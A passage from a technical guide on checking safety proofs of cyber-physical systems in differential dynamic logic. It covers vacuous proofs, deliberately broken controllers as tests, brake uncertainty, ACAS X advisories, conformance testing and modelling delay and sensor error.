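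That proof can be awkward in a large model, so their second theorem splits it into two parts. It uses an invariant J(s, e, a) that depends on the acceleration. For the car, it means that the car could still stop after one cycle at a. With a₁ as ordinary full braking, J(s, e, a₁) is simply the condition that the car has room to stop now. The theorem's condition is that for some s, e and a₁,

ψ:  J(s, e, a₁) ∧ `⟨env; aux⟩`(¬J(s, e, a) ∧ `⟨plant⟩` ¬J(s, e, a₁))

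ψ means that the driving software can request something that breaks the invariant, and the motion that follows does not always restore it. If ψ is valid, the safety controller has to intervene in at least one run to keep the invariant.

The corrected model satisfies ψ, and the earlier numbers provide an example. The car at rest has room to stop. A request for 1.8 m/s² is within the permitted bounds, but following it for one second would leave the car without enough room to stop, so the safety controller rejects the request.

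The journal version of the study, *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024), also shows how to prove the conditions in KeYmaera X. It relates the resulting invariant to the maximal control invariant set, the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe forever. For the braking car, this set consists of the states with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B).

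### What the two conditions do not catch

The first condition depends on R, which the analyst writes. With c ≤ c₁, the condition does not cover an obstacle that rolls towards the car. If R is empty, ρ is true for every model, so checking ρ cannot reveal a vacuous proof. An assessor therefore has to review R as carefully as the assumptions in the theorem.

The second condition requires only one run in which the safety controller matters. ψ would still be true for a model in which the controller works at walking pace but is idle at 20 m/s.

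Neither condition replaces the other. Deleting the safety controller from the model with the moving obstacle breaks the invariant x ≤ c, because a car at rest with its bumper at the obstacle can then accelerate through it. The controller in that model is therefore necessary, but it is also faulty, and only the first condition exposes the fault.

Both theorems relate parts of the model to each other, so they cannot show that the real brakes are weaker than b or that the postcondition describes the wrong kind of safety. Selvaraj and colleagues address two modelling errors and leave others to future work.

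### Finding out what the proof used

An analyst can tell from a finished proof which assumptions it needed. In *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) label every condition and statement in a dL formula and track the labels through the proof. Their method then lists which parts the analyst could remove or relax without breaking the proof. They prove that the suggested changes preserve validity and that the method applies to any valid dL formula.

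One example is a skydiver who must not land too fast. The model lets the skydiver continue in free fall only above 100 m, but the proof never uses this height. The unused condition is helpful here, because it shows that the theorem holds without the height limit and so covers more cases than the model describes.

A safety proof that doesn't use the controller may be vacuous. If the braking car's evolution domain includes d ≥ 0, the domain alone implies that the motion is safe, and the proof doesn't use the guard. Dotzel and colleagues call this a typical vacuous proof, because a condition meant to describe physics already contains the conclusion.

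Tools for ordinary software offer similar checks. Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an option that warns when a proof succeeds without using its goal, which indicates contradictory assumptions. It can also point out code that the proof never used, which a programmer could change arbitrarily without making verification fail. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) says that most existing techniques look only for vacuous proofs, often by trying to prove a contradiction at various points in the program. It also describes a broader idea from model checking, which counts part of a system as covered if changing it could make verification fail.

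An assessor can apply that idea by hand, by breaking the controller on purpose.

### A test procedure

To **find a starting state**, the assessor substitutes realistic numbers into every starting condition. For the braking car, v = 20, d = 45, A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.1 satisfy them all. Numbers from the intended use are best, because a condition that only a parked car satisfies would pass a purely formal search.

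**Prove that a cycle can run.** The diamond formula must concern the body of the loop, because a loop can always run zero times. It must also require time to pass, because the motion can last zero seconds. One way to write it uses a separate clock u with u' = 1, which no statement resets:

J ∧ u = 0 → `⟨control; motion⟩` u > 0

Here J is the invariant used in the safety proof. The check starts from J instead of the initial condition because many of the errors above stop the model only later in the journey. It uses a separate clock because the error may lie in the handling of t.

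This check finds a gap in the braking car model. If the car is at rest less than 14 mm from the obstacle, the guard is false and the controller can only brake. Braking would make v negative, which the evolution domain forbids, so time cannot pass. This is harmless while the obstacle stands still, but if another vehicle could roll into the stopped car, the proof would miss the collision. Adding the option `?(v = 0); a := 0` from the tutorial closes the gap.

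If a controller has several branches, the assessor should repeat the check for each one. Otherwise a working brake branch can hide a test in the acceleration branch that can never pass. The assessor can also use another diamond formula to check that some run takes the car from 45 m at 20 m/s to a state where the guard is false and the controller has to brake.

The assessor can replace the controller with one that never brakes, which for the braking car is just `a := A`. In a model with separate driving software, the assessor deletes the safety controller and lets every request through. The safety theorem should then be false.

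A failed proof attempt does not show that the safety property is false, since the prover may only have run out of time or lacked a good invariant. The assessor should ask for a counterexample. In the braking car example, the car could start at 1 m/s with the obstacle 0.1 m away, which is exactly its braking distance. If it then accelerates for one cycle, it travels 0.11 m and ends up 1 cm past the obstacle's position.

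**The next check replaces it with a controller that brakes slightly too late.** The one-cycle guard is a good choice because it looks plausible. It allows a car that starts at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, to accelerate for one cycle. The car then has 37.99 m left but needs 40.804 m to stop, so even if it brakes from then on, it stops 2.814 m past the obstacle's position. If the theorem is still provable, the model is discarding this run.

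The table shows which checks reveal each error. "Yes" means that the check gives a result it should not give for a sound model.

| Error in the model | No starting state | Time cannot pass | Proof survives without braking | Proof survives the one-cycle guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory starting conditions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible test before the motion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
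| Room to stop assumed in every cycle | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clock never reset | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| d ≥ 0 in the evolution domain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test v = 0 after the loop | No | No | Yes | No |
| Obstacle forced to move away | No | No | No | Yes |
| Driving software assumed safe | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two broken controllers together reveal all eight errors. The first two checks are still worth doing because they take less effort and help locate the fault. Other models will need other broken controllers, and mistakes the design team has made are a good source of them.

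**Consider a game.** A box formula already covers every move that the environment is allowed to make. But it also treats a controller without any available action as safe, since that controller produces no runs. A mixed formula for one cycle avoids this:

J → `[env]⟨ctrl⟩[plant]` J

Quesel and colleagues read such combinations as meaning that for every behaviour of one program, another program has a suitable reaction. Here, whatever the environment does, the controller must have some action after which the motion preserves J. An impossible test in the controller now makes the formula false. The formula supplements the safety theorem but cannot replace it, because it does not show that the installed controller picks the right action.

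Differential game logic extends dL to contests of this kind over many rounds. A player who cannot pass a required test loses, so a controller can still win by leaving the environment without a legal move. It can also still benefit from rules that forbid the obstacle to stay put, as in the study of the moving obstacle. The environment's rules therefore need the same scrutiny in a game. For the obstacle, one repair is to let it always stay where it is, and to apply the distance test only to new obstacles:

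`env`:  ?true ∪ (c := *; ?(c − x ≥ v²/(2b)))

With this rule, the obstacle can stay at 1 m while the car approaches at 1.8 m/s. The car with the one-cycle guard then hits it in the model as well, so the safety theorem is false. Selvaraj and colleagues regard such changes as good practice but caution that repairing one model does not solve the problem in general.

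## Test the equations against physical behaviour

The model of the braking car omits tyres, suspension and air resistance, and its road is level. Model compliance allows such omissions as long as the model's behaviours include everything the real car can do. Behaviours that no real car could produce only make the theorem harder to prove. An assessor should therefore check which real behaviours the equations exclude, which can have little to do with how realistic the equations look.

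The bouncing ball in Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) shows how a model can differ from physical behaviour. When the ball hits the ground, the model instantly reverses its velocity and multiplies its speed by a constant c. Platzer proves that the ball never rises above its starting height, and sets c = 1 to keep the formulas short. With c = 1 the ball loses no speed when it bounces and so bounces forever. Every real ball loses some speed, so its motion stops matching the model at the first bounce. If c may take any value from 0 to 1, the model also covers balls that lose speed, and the height limit still holds.

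### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

With B = 5 m/s², the guard lets a car at 20 m/s accelerate when the obstacle is 42.814 m away. If the brakes are wet and deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 20.2²/(2 × 4) = 51.005 m to stop after one cycle of acceleration. Adding the 2.01 m covered during that cycle gives 53.015 m. This is 10.201 m more than the available distance, so the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

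Small errors matter more than one might expect. If a car starts braking at the last moment the model permits, from speed v, and its real braking b is below B, it reaches the obstacle at

v√(1 − b/B)

Impact speed is proportional to the square root of the braking shortfall, so brakes that are 1% too weak lead to an impact at a tenth of the original speed. If an engineer measures 4.95 m/s² and rounds it up to 5, a vehicle that starts braking at 20 m/s can collide at 2 m/s.

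### Widening the model, and what it costs

The simplest repair is to use a worst-case constant. The theorem holds for every positive B, so the engineer can put B = 4 into the guard without proving anything new. The car must then be more cautious, keeping 53.015 m clear at 20 m/s even on a dry road. Adding a second worst case increases this distance further. A 5% downhill slope reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s² and increases acceleration by the same amount. With B = 3.5 and A = 2.5, the guard requires about 60.6 m, 40% more than the original.

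A rain sensor that switches between two values of B could recover some of this distance, but the guard would then have to use the value for the worst surface between the car and the obstacle. A car that keeps 42.814 m clear on a dry stretch cannot stop in time if the rest of the road is wet.

Another choice is an interval. The braking branch can pick any deceleration between 4 and 7 m/s² in each cycle:

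`a := *; ?(−7 ≤ a ≤ −4)`

The model now covers dry roads, wet roads and brakes that change from one cycle to the next. The guard uses only the interval's lower limit of 4, so it is no more cautious than it would be with the worst-case constant. The old invariant still works, as it did after the earlier repair for stronger brakes.

The deceleration still stays constant within each stretch of modelled motion, but real brakes pulse and fade. A differential inclusion removes this restriction by replacing the equation v' = a with a condition on v', here −7 ≤ v' ≤ −4, that must hold at every instant. The deceleration can then vary in any way between the two limits.

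This breaks the last step of the earlier proof, which replaced the differential equation with its solution, because an inclusion has infinitely many solutions. The proof can instead use a region that the motion never leaves. For the braking car, this region consists of the states with spare room, and the spare room changes at the rate

(d − v²/(2B))' = −v(1 + v'/B)

If v' is at most −B, this rate is never negative. The car therefore stays in the region however its brakes pulse, and we can show this without calculating its path. A condition that can be shown in this way to stay true throughout the motion is called a differential invariant.

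The accelerating branch needs a region that changes with time. A suitable one is the old guard, with the full cycle T replaced by the time left, T − t:

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A(T − t)²/2 + v(T − t))

This inequality is the guard at the start of the cycle and the braking-distance condition at the end. Its left side minus its right side changes at the rate (A − v')(v/B + (A/B + 1)(T − t)), which is never negative while v' is at most A. The old guard is therefore safe for any acceleration curve that never exceeds A. Extending the proof to these curves requires finding the region, but it doesn't require a more cautious guard.

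Sometimes a model that covers more physical behaviour requires a different controller. Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a surgical robot whose surgeon pushes with constant force during each step. They then let the force change at a constant rate, which allows curved paths, including some that first move away from the forbidden boundary and then turn back towards it. The final controller has a separate case for each kind of path. The model still assumes that the robot's control circuit is fast and accurate enough for its imperfections to be negligible, which only measurements on the robot can confirm.

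### A throat robot modelled four times

Natalie McClain, a student at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used dL to model a robot that carries a laser into the larynx to treat tumours on the vocal folds. The safety requirement was that the instrument must not stab the wall of the larynx. McClain (2023), in *ScreamaeraX*, describes four models:

| Model | Larynx | Motion | Proof in KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
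| Flat | Rectangle | Sliding in two directions | Automatic |
| Polar | Cylinder | Sliding along the axis, turning around it, moving towards or away from it | Automatic with a loop invariant |
| Cartesian | Cylinder | The same motion in x, y and z coordinates | Needs an extra condition on the motion |
| Hinge | Cylinder | Sliding in three directions, twisting, and a rigid tip that bends at a hinge | Many separate cases, with irrelevant assumptions hidden by hand |

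The proofs became much harder, partly because of the choice of coordinates. The polar and Cartesian models describe the same motion, but the automatic proof failed for some cases in Cartesian coordinates. McClain supplied the missing condition, which is that the instrument's distance from the axis, plus the furthest it can still move outwards in the time left, is less than the radius of the larynx. The time-dependent region for the accelerating car works the same way.

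For the hinge model, McClain avoided square roots by measuring the hinge's distance from the axis as |x| + |y|, which is never less than the true distance. The permitted positions therefore form a diamond inside the circle that the true distance would allow, with only 64% of the circle's area.

More realistic equations did not always bring the model closer to the real robot. The Cartesian model starts the instrument on the axis, but its equations divide by the distance from the axis, so they define no motion from the starting position. In the hinge model, both angular speeds must be zero or positive, so the surgeon can bend the tip but never straighten it.

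The hinge model's safety condition is also too weak. It only requires the tip's x and y coordinates to each be below the radius R. A tip at x = y = 0.9R meets both requirements, although it is 1.27R from the axis and so inside the wall. The loop invariant is stronger. It keeps the hinge at least the length of the tip away from the wall, so the tip cannot reach the wall at any angle. An assessor could use the invariant to prove the intended safety condition and allow the tip to straighten.

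McClain hoped to add a more accurate model of bending but did not finish it. The hinge model may be enough for this safety requirement. No part of a flexible tip of length r can be further than r from its base, however it curves, so the same invariant keeps it off the wall.

All four models treat acceleration as negligible, which is risky because an instrument that moves at 20 mm/s and takes 0.1 s to stop would travel 1 mm further than the models allow. Modelling the larynx as a cylinder could also be a problem, because real larynges have complex shapes that differ between patients. The modelled space has to fit inside the real space, so the radius R must come from the narrowest part of the patient's larynx that the instrument will enter. McClain left applying the models to the robot for future work.

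### ACAS X: safe regions and a real advisory table

ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system, advises pilots to change or hold their vertical speed. It uses a precomputed table of scores that is too large to verify directly. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead uses dL to prove the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, and then compares them with the table. Advice is safe if the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

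In the model, the pilot may take up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory. Until she responds, she may accelerate up or down within a limit, usually half of gravity (g/2). She must then accelerate towards the advised vertical speed at g/4 or more. The model assumes that the other aircraft's vertical speed never changes and that, seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. The theorem no longer applies if the other pilot starts to climb or turn.

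When the advice is to climb, the proof checks the flight path produced by the slowest response that the model permits. The infinitely many other permitted paths all lie above this one, so an intruder safely below it is safe from them all.

This works only while a stronger response is always safer. If ACAS X may later reverse its advice from climbing to descending, a pilot who has climbed too fast is also in danger. Jeannin and colleagues therefore made two changes to analyse later advice. They added upper limits on acceleration and vertical speed, and they put the pilot's choice of acceleration in an inner loop so that she can change it any number of times before the next advisory.

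The proofs involved up to 18 variables, and most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic. The team described each safe region in two ways and proved the descriptions equivalent. The first uses all points on the slowest path, which made the safety proof easier. The second is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly.

#### What the comparison found

The table, from version 13 of the system, stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. A cluster of ten computers took about eight days to check them under 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition but other advice would have passed.

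Jeannin and colleagues first required advice to remain safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Of about 196 billion states with no previous advisory, roughly 15 billion were counterexamples. The designers of ACAS X considered many of these false alarms, because the system deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues then proved a second condition, which also accepts advice that a later advisory can still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

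Some of the advice was clearly bad. In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft passes more than 500 feet above the intruder. The advice in the table is not to climb. If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the aircraft come dangerously close. The ACAS X team had found the same fault independently in simulations and was addressing it in a later version.

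Widening the model to allow more pilot behaviour also increased the counts. When the pilot was slow to respond, allowing her to accelerate at up to g/2 before responding, rather than hardly at all, increased the counterexamples to the second condition from 32 million to 899 million. The number of states in which no advice passed rose from 11.6 billion to 14.2 billion. Jeannin and colleagues note that a pilot who accelerates at g/2 in the wrong direction may be unrealistic.

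A lower counterexample count does not necessarily mean that the system is safer. With the tightest limit on acceleration, increasing the pilots' response delay from zero to one second reduced the count from 266 million to 100 million. A state counts as a counterexample only if some other advice would pass, and fewer states have any such advice when pilots respond more slowly.

#### What it established

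The theorem guarantees safety within the model whenever the advice meets the proved conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a counterexample warrants investigation but does not prove that a collision would follow. The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it covers only the states stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

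The comparison tested the advice against the model but did not test whether the model matches real pilots and aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues took the minimum acceleration for following an advisory from the ACAS X specification and chose the delays and the other acceleration limits themselves. Pilots do not always comply with advisories. They mention, for example, the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which the earlier warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Checking the assumptions about pilots would require recordings of how pilots respond.

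### Comparing recordings with the model

Before deployment, engineers can measure the constants in a model and then test whether recorded behaviour fits it. The second step is conformance testing. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2019), in *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, survey different definitions of a good fit and give guidance on choosing among them. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, work with three:

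- Reachset conformance requires each measured value to be one that the model could have reached at that time.
- Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole recording.
- Simulation conformance also requires that run to reproduce the machine's internal states.

Suppose a car is modelled as braking at some constant rate between 4 and 6 m/s². Starting from 20 m/s, its predicted speed is between 14 and 16 m/s after one second and between 8 and 12 m/s after two. A recording of the real car shows 16 m/s and then 8 m/s. Both values are in range, so the recording passes the reachset test. It fails the trace test because the car braked at 4 m/s² in the first second and 8 m/s² in the next.

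If the model never reaches an unsafe output, reachset conformance is enough to guarantee the same of the machine, provided the machine receives the same inputs. Mitsch and Platzer define model compliance in terms of changes of state, so simulation conformance is the closest match. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show that engineers can test simulation conformance one step at a time by restarting the model from each measured state. For the braking car, engineers would check whether the model permits the recorded change in distance and speed over each control cycle.

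A single set of measured constants is not enough, as bench tests of a car brake show. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested the brake under eight conditions, including wet and corroded surfaces. When they fitted a model to each test separately, one constant for the build-up of pressure ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. A single model fitted to six of the tests had more than twice the squared torque error of the worst separate model.

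They then added bounded uncertainty to the single model and made the bounds just large enough to contain all six recordings. The widened model also contained the two recordings they had held back. This is only limited evidence for the bounds, because both held-back tests used dry brakes at moderate starting temperatures, while the wet and corroded tests were among the six used for fitting.

The statistical guarantee is weak too. If engineers fit k bounds to n test runs, the model contains a new, comparable run with an average probability of at least

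1 − k/(n + 1)

With six bounds and six runs, the average guarantee is only one in seven. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say a useful guarantee would need many more tests, over a broader range of conditions and with varying brake commands. With six bounds, an average guarantee of 99% takes 599 runs.

The same formula applies to a single constant such as B. If an engineer sets B to the lowest deceleration measured in 99 full stops, the probability that the next comparable stop is weaker averages at most 1%. Because a later stop can still be weaker than any of those measured, the guard needs a margin below the lowest value.

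A software update can also end conformance. When Lützow, Urbano and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure rose faster and the old model no longer contained the whole recording, so they enlarged the bounds. After such a change, a dL proof may need only new numbers in the guard, but if the response has a new form, the equations have to change and the proof must be repeated.

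Teams can do some of this work independently. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, so is the combined model, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. They used this result to combine models of the brake's hydraulics and friction. The combined model was more conservative than one fitted to the whole brake.

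### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose an engineer fixes the model first, then records 1,000 independent runs, and all of them fit. If the true rate of violations is p per run, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1000

If more than about 0.3% of runs violated the model, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 independent test runs would be below 5%. After 1,000 clean runs, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of comparable runs violate the model. A fleet that makes 100,000 emergency stops a year could still have 300 violations a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, the engineer would need about three million clean runs.

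A vehicle can violate the model without crashing. The limit also doesn't carry over to runs longer than those tested. If each test was a ten-second stop, the result provides little evidence about an hour of driving, which offers many more chances for a violation.

The limit can also be higher if the engineer used the same runs to fit the model. It remains 0.3% for one fitted bound, but the formula of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff gives about 0.9% for five. Keeping separate runs for the final test avoids this increase.

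The hardest requirement to meet is that the test runs must be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later use. A thousand stops by one car on one dry afternoon give no statistical limit for wet roads or worn tyres. Even a representative sample can give only a loose limit for rare conditions. If 50 of the 1,000 runs took place in rain and all of them fitted the model, the limit for rain alone is 5.8%.

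Engineers often choose difficult tests on purpose. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) treats conformance testing as a search for cases where a model and its implementation behave differently. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) includes a procedure that generates tests with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next test. Such searches are good at finding faults, but they do not measure how often faults occur in normal use. An assessor should therefore ask for a random sample of normal use as well as a deliberate search.

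The industrial robot data in the study by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show two further limits. Each test case is a short window cut at random from recordings of 34 planned movements, so the statistical guarantee applies to more windows from those movements, not to new movements. The recordings were also smoothed and reduced to ten samples a second, so the guarantee concerns the filtered signals. This processing could remove a brief jolt before anyone compares the data with the model.

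## Allow for delay, sampling and measurement error

A car can follow the model's equations exactly and still hit the obstacle, because its controller uses slightly old and slightly wrong readings and its brakes respond late. The theorem about `car` allows for only one such imperfection, the wait of up to T seconds between runs of the controller.

### Reacting to an event or to a clock

An event-triggered model runs the controller at the exact moment an event occurs. For the braking car, the event is the remaining distance falling to the braking distance, v²/(2B). An evolution domain constraint interrupts the modeled motion at that point, so the controller cannot miss the event. The car may accelerate until it has just enough room to brake, then stop exactly at the obstacle. The proof is short because it requires no prediction.

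In *Differential Refinement Logic*, Loos and Platzer (2016) rule out building such a controller because it needs continuous sensing. A controller that uses the same threshold but runs every 0.1 s might measure 40.01 m to the obstacle when the car is moving at 20 m/s, and accelerate for one more cycle before braking. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s.

A time-triggered model, such as `car`, runs the controller at least once every T seconds. Platzer (2018) notes in *Reactions & Delays* that such models can be easier to develop, but that delays complicate both the control logic and the safety argument. The controller has to act on a prediction, which can be wrong even when it is plausible.

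His earlier lecture notes show this with the ball that a paddle must keep at or below height 5. The controller now runs at least once a second, and gravity is set to 1 to keep the numbers simple.

- The original controller hits the ball when it finds it between heights 4 and 5. But the ball can be at height 3 at one check and at height 6 at the next.
- A second controller predicts the height one second ahead, h + v − ½, and hits the ball if the result is above 5. This misses a ball that rises too high and falls back within the second. From height 4.9 with upward speed 0.5, the ball peaks at 5.025 and is back at 4.9 when the second ends.
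- A third also checks whether the ball has enough energy to pass height 5 at all. In this model the ball never loses energy, so the check gives the same answer near the floor as near the limit. The paddle hits the ball straight away, which is safe but spoils the game.
- The last version applies the energy check only to balls rising at less than 1, since no faster ball can reach its peak within a second.

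The braking car is simpler because it never reverses, so its closest approach in a cycle is always at the end. But a careless formula can let it reverse on paper. Mitsch and colleagues wanted a less cautious guard for their robots, one that uses the acceleration a that the controller has actually chosen instead of the maximum A. For a stationary obstacle, the obvious version is

v²/(2B) + (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

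If a car with B = 5 m/s² and a one-second cycle brakes at 4 m/s² from a speed of 2 m/s, it stops after half a second, having travelled 0.5 m. The formula gives only 0.4 m because it treats the car as rolling backwards for the other half second. The robots therefore use a separate formula when the chosen acceleration would stop them within the cycle.

### Carrying the proof across

Platzer recommends verifying an event-triggered design first and then refining it into a time-triggered one. This used to mean redoing every proof. *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014) describes robotics projects that reverified every property after switching to time-triggered control or adding sensor uncertainty.

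The refinement relation α ≤ β, introduced earlier for fitting a detailed controller to the envelope, avoids the second proof. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) expresses the whole task for a car as a single formula: if there is enough braking distance at the start, the time-triggered car refines the event-triggered car, and the event-triggered car is safe. So the time-triggered car is also safe.

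Comparing the two programs piece by piece does not work. A motion that may last T seconds is not a special case of a motion that must stop at a threshold. It becomes one only after a controller that has reacted early enough, so Loos and Platzer place the comparison after the controller:

`[control](timed motion ≤ event motion)`

Prebet and Platzer carry out the conversion in KeYmaera X in four steps. Their event-triggered car has two regions of motion, one on each side of the threshold.

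1. Remove the region beyond the threshold.
2. Add a clock to the motion.
3. Replace the test for acceleration with the stricter guard that allows for T.
4. Replace the constraint that stops the motion at the threshold with t ≤ T.

After step 1, the program looks like one of the vacuous models described earlier, because the car cannot cross the threshold whatever the controller does. This is harmless because step 4 removes the constraint. To justify removing it, the engineer has to prove that the new controller never lets the car cross the threshold within T seconds, which is the same argument about spare room that took up most of the direct proof. The arithmetic behind step 3 is simple enough for the prover to do automatically.

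### What a single T hides

In `car`, the controller reads the current distance, then decides and brakes instantly. In a real car, a sensor reading is some milliseconds old when the controller receives it. The controller takes time to compute, the command takes time to reach the brakes, and the brakes take time to build up force. The table gives an illustrative worst case for each delay. The last column assumes the car accelerates at A throughout.

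| Delay | Longest duration | Running total | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the controller's next run | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 42.814 m |
| Age of the sensor reading | 0.05 s | 0.15 s | 44.232 m |
| Computation | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 45.085 m |
| Communication | 0.02 s | 0.20 s | 45.656 m |
| Actuator lag | 0.20 s | 0.40 s | 51.424 m |

The model includes only the first row, so it omits 0.3 s of lag. The old guard allows a car to start accelerating at 42.814 m, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 9.3 m/s.

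The engineer has to use the longest possible delays, because the theorem must hold in every cycle. For instance, if the network between the computer and the brakes loses a message, the brakes have to wait for the next one. Allowing for one lost message adds a full cycle to the delay and raises the distance to 54.35 m.

The distance the car needs also depends on what it does during each delay. If a braking command cuts the engine power at once and only the brake pressure takes time to build, the car doesn't speed up during the last 0.2 s and needs 49.736 m, about 1.7 m less. An engineer can claim this reduction only with a model that treats the two phases separately.

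### Putting the lag into the model

The quickest repair is to set T to the total delay of 0.4 s. The theorem holds for every positive T, and the guard becomes 51.424 m, as required. But the starting condition is still wrong, because the model assumes that a braking command works at once. It therefore accepts a car that starts 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. With 0.3 s of lag, that car travels 6 m at constant speed before it begins to slow down.

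Modeling the lag explicitly fixes both. Let L be the longest time between a sensor reading and the brakes' response to it, here 0.3 s. Each control step represents the moment of the reading, and a new variable r holds the longest time that may still pass before the brakes act.

```
(
  (  ?(d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A(T+L)²/2 + v(T+L)));  r := T + L
     ∪
     ?true  );
  (  ?(r > 0);  a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A);
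     { d' = −v, v' = a, r' = −1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ 0 }
     ∪
     ?(r = 0);  a := −B;
     { d' = −v, v' = a  &  v ≥ 0 }  )
)*
```

When the controller permits acceleration, it may take T seconds until the next reading and another L seconds until the brakes respond, so r becomes T + L. When it orders braking, r simply continues to run down. Until r reaches zero the car may do anything within its limits, including accelerating fully on an earlier command. After that it brakes. (As in `car`, a stopped car needs one more option that lets it stand still.)

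The loop invariant is

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Ar²/2 + vr)

This invariant is the time-dependent region from the earlier proof about varying acceleration, with r as the time left. While r decreases to zero, no acceleration up to A can take the car out of the region. When r reaches zero, the invariant reduces to the braking-distance condition, which braking preserves. The guard is the invariant with r = T + L.

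The invariant is now also the starting condition. If the system has just taken its first reading at 20 m/s and ordered the car to brake, r is 0.3 s and the car needs 48.526 m instead of 40 m.

### Delay between components

Large systems consist of components that different teams model separately. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2017), in *Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification*, show how to combine the proofs. In their example, a robot follows speed advice from a remote control unless an obstacle is too close. Each component has a contract that limits how its output may change. The remote control guarantees that two consecutive pieces of advice differ by at most D. The obstacle has a top speed S and guarantees

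|p − p⁻| ≤ S(t − t⁻)

where p⁻ is its position at the previous exchange of information and t − t⁻ is the time since then. The second kind of guarantee is a delay contract. All components share one clock. Without it, the robot's proof might let the robot drive for one second while the obstacle covered the distance of a tenth of a second.

Müller and colleagues prove that the combined system is safe if every component satisfies its contract and every output guarantee implies the receiving component's assumption. In three of their four case studies, checking the components took less time than checking a single large model. For the remote-controlled robot, it took 189 seconds instead of 1,934.

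In a delay contract, components exchange values instantly and without loss, so the contract does not cover transmission delay, despite its name. The paper leaves unreliable transmission to future work. If a message takes 0.1 s to arrive and the obstacle moves at up to 3 m/s, the obstacle can be 0.3 m from its reported position when the robot receives the message, and the robot's margin has to include that distance.

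A model can also synchronise events that are independent in reality. In the simpler robot models of Mitsch and colleagues, an obstacle can change direction only when the robot's controller runs. They later put the obstacle's decisions and the motion into an inner loop, so the obstacle can change direction any number of times before the robot's controller runs again. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues does the same by allowing rounds in which the car's own controller does not run, as long as it last ran less than T seconds ago.

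### True values and readings

To model measurement error, the engineer needs two variables for each measured quantity. Let d and v be the true distance and speed, and let d̂ and v̂ be the readings. At the start of every cycle, the sensors produce new readings within E and F of the true values:

```
d̂ := *;  ?(d − E ≤ d̂ ≤ d + E);
v̂ := *;  ?(v̂ ≥ 0 ∧ v − F ≤ v̂ ≤ v + F)
```

These tests cannot block a run, because a perfect reading always passes. The controller then assumes that the obstacle is as near, and the car as fast, as the readings allow:

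d̂ − E ≥ (v̂ + F)²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + (v̂ + F)T)

The true distance is at least d̂ − E and the true speed is at most v̂ + F. The new guard therefore implies the old one for the true values, and the rest of the old proof still works.

With errors of up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.3 m/s in speed, a car whose speedometer shows 20 m/s may be travelling at 20.3 m/s. At that speed it needs 44.065 m, so the distance reading must be at least 44.565 m. A controller that applied the old guard directly to its readings could accelerate when the true distance was only 42.314 m, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s.

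The differential equations and the postcondition must use the true variables, and the controller must use only the readings. An engineer who writes the readings d̂ and v̂ everywhere has only renamed the variables in the original theorem. KeYmaera X still accepts the proof, but the proof now shows only that the *reading* never falls below zero. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m, a car that stops at a reading of zero has already hit the obstacle.

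A controller model can also use true values in places that are easy to miss. When Mitsch and colleagues add speed error to their robot model, one branch of the controller still tests whether the true speed is zero. They keep the test because they reason that a robot should be able to tell when it has stopped. That is reasonable for many robots, but it is an extra assumption about the hardware and belongs on the assessor's list.

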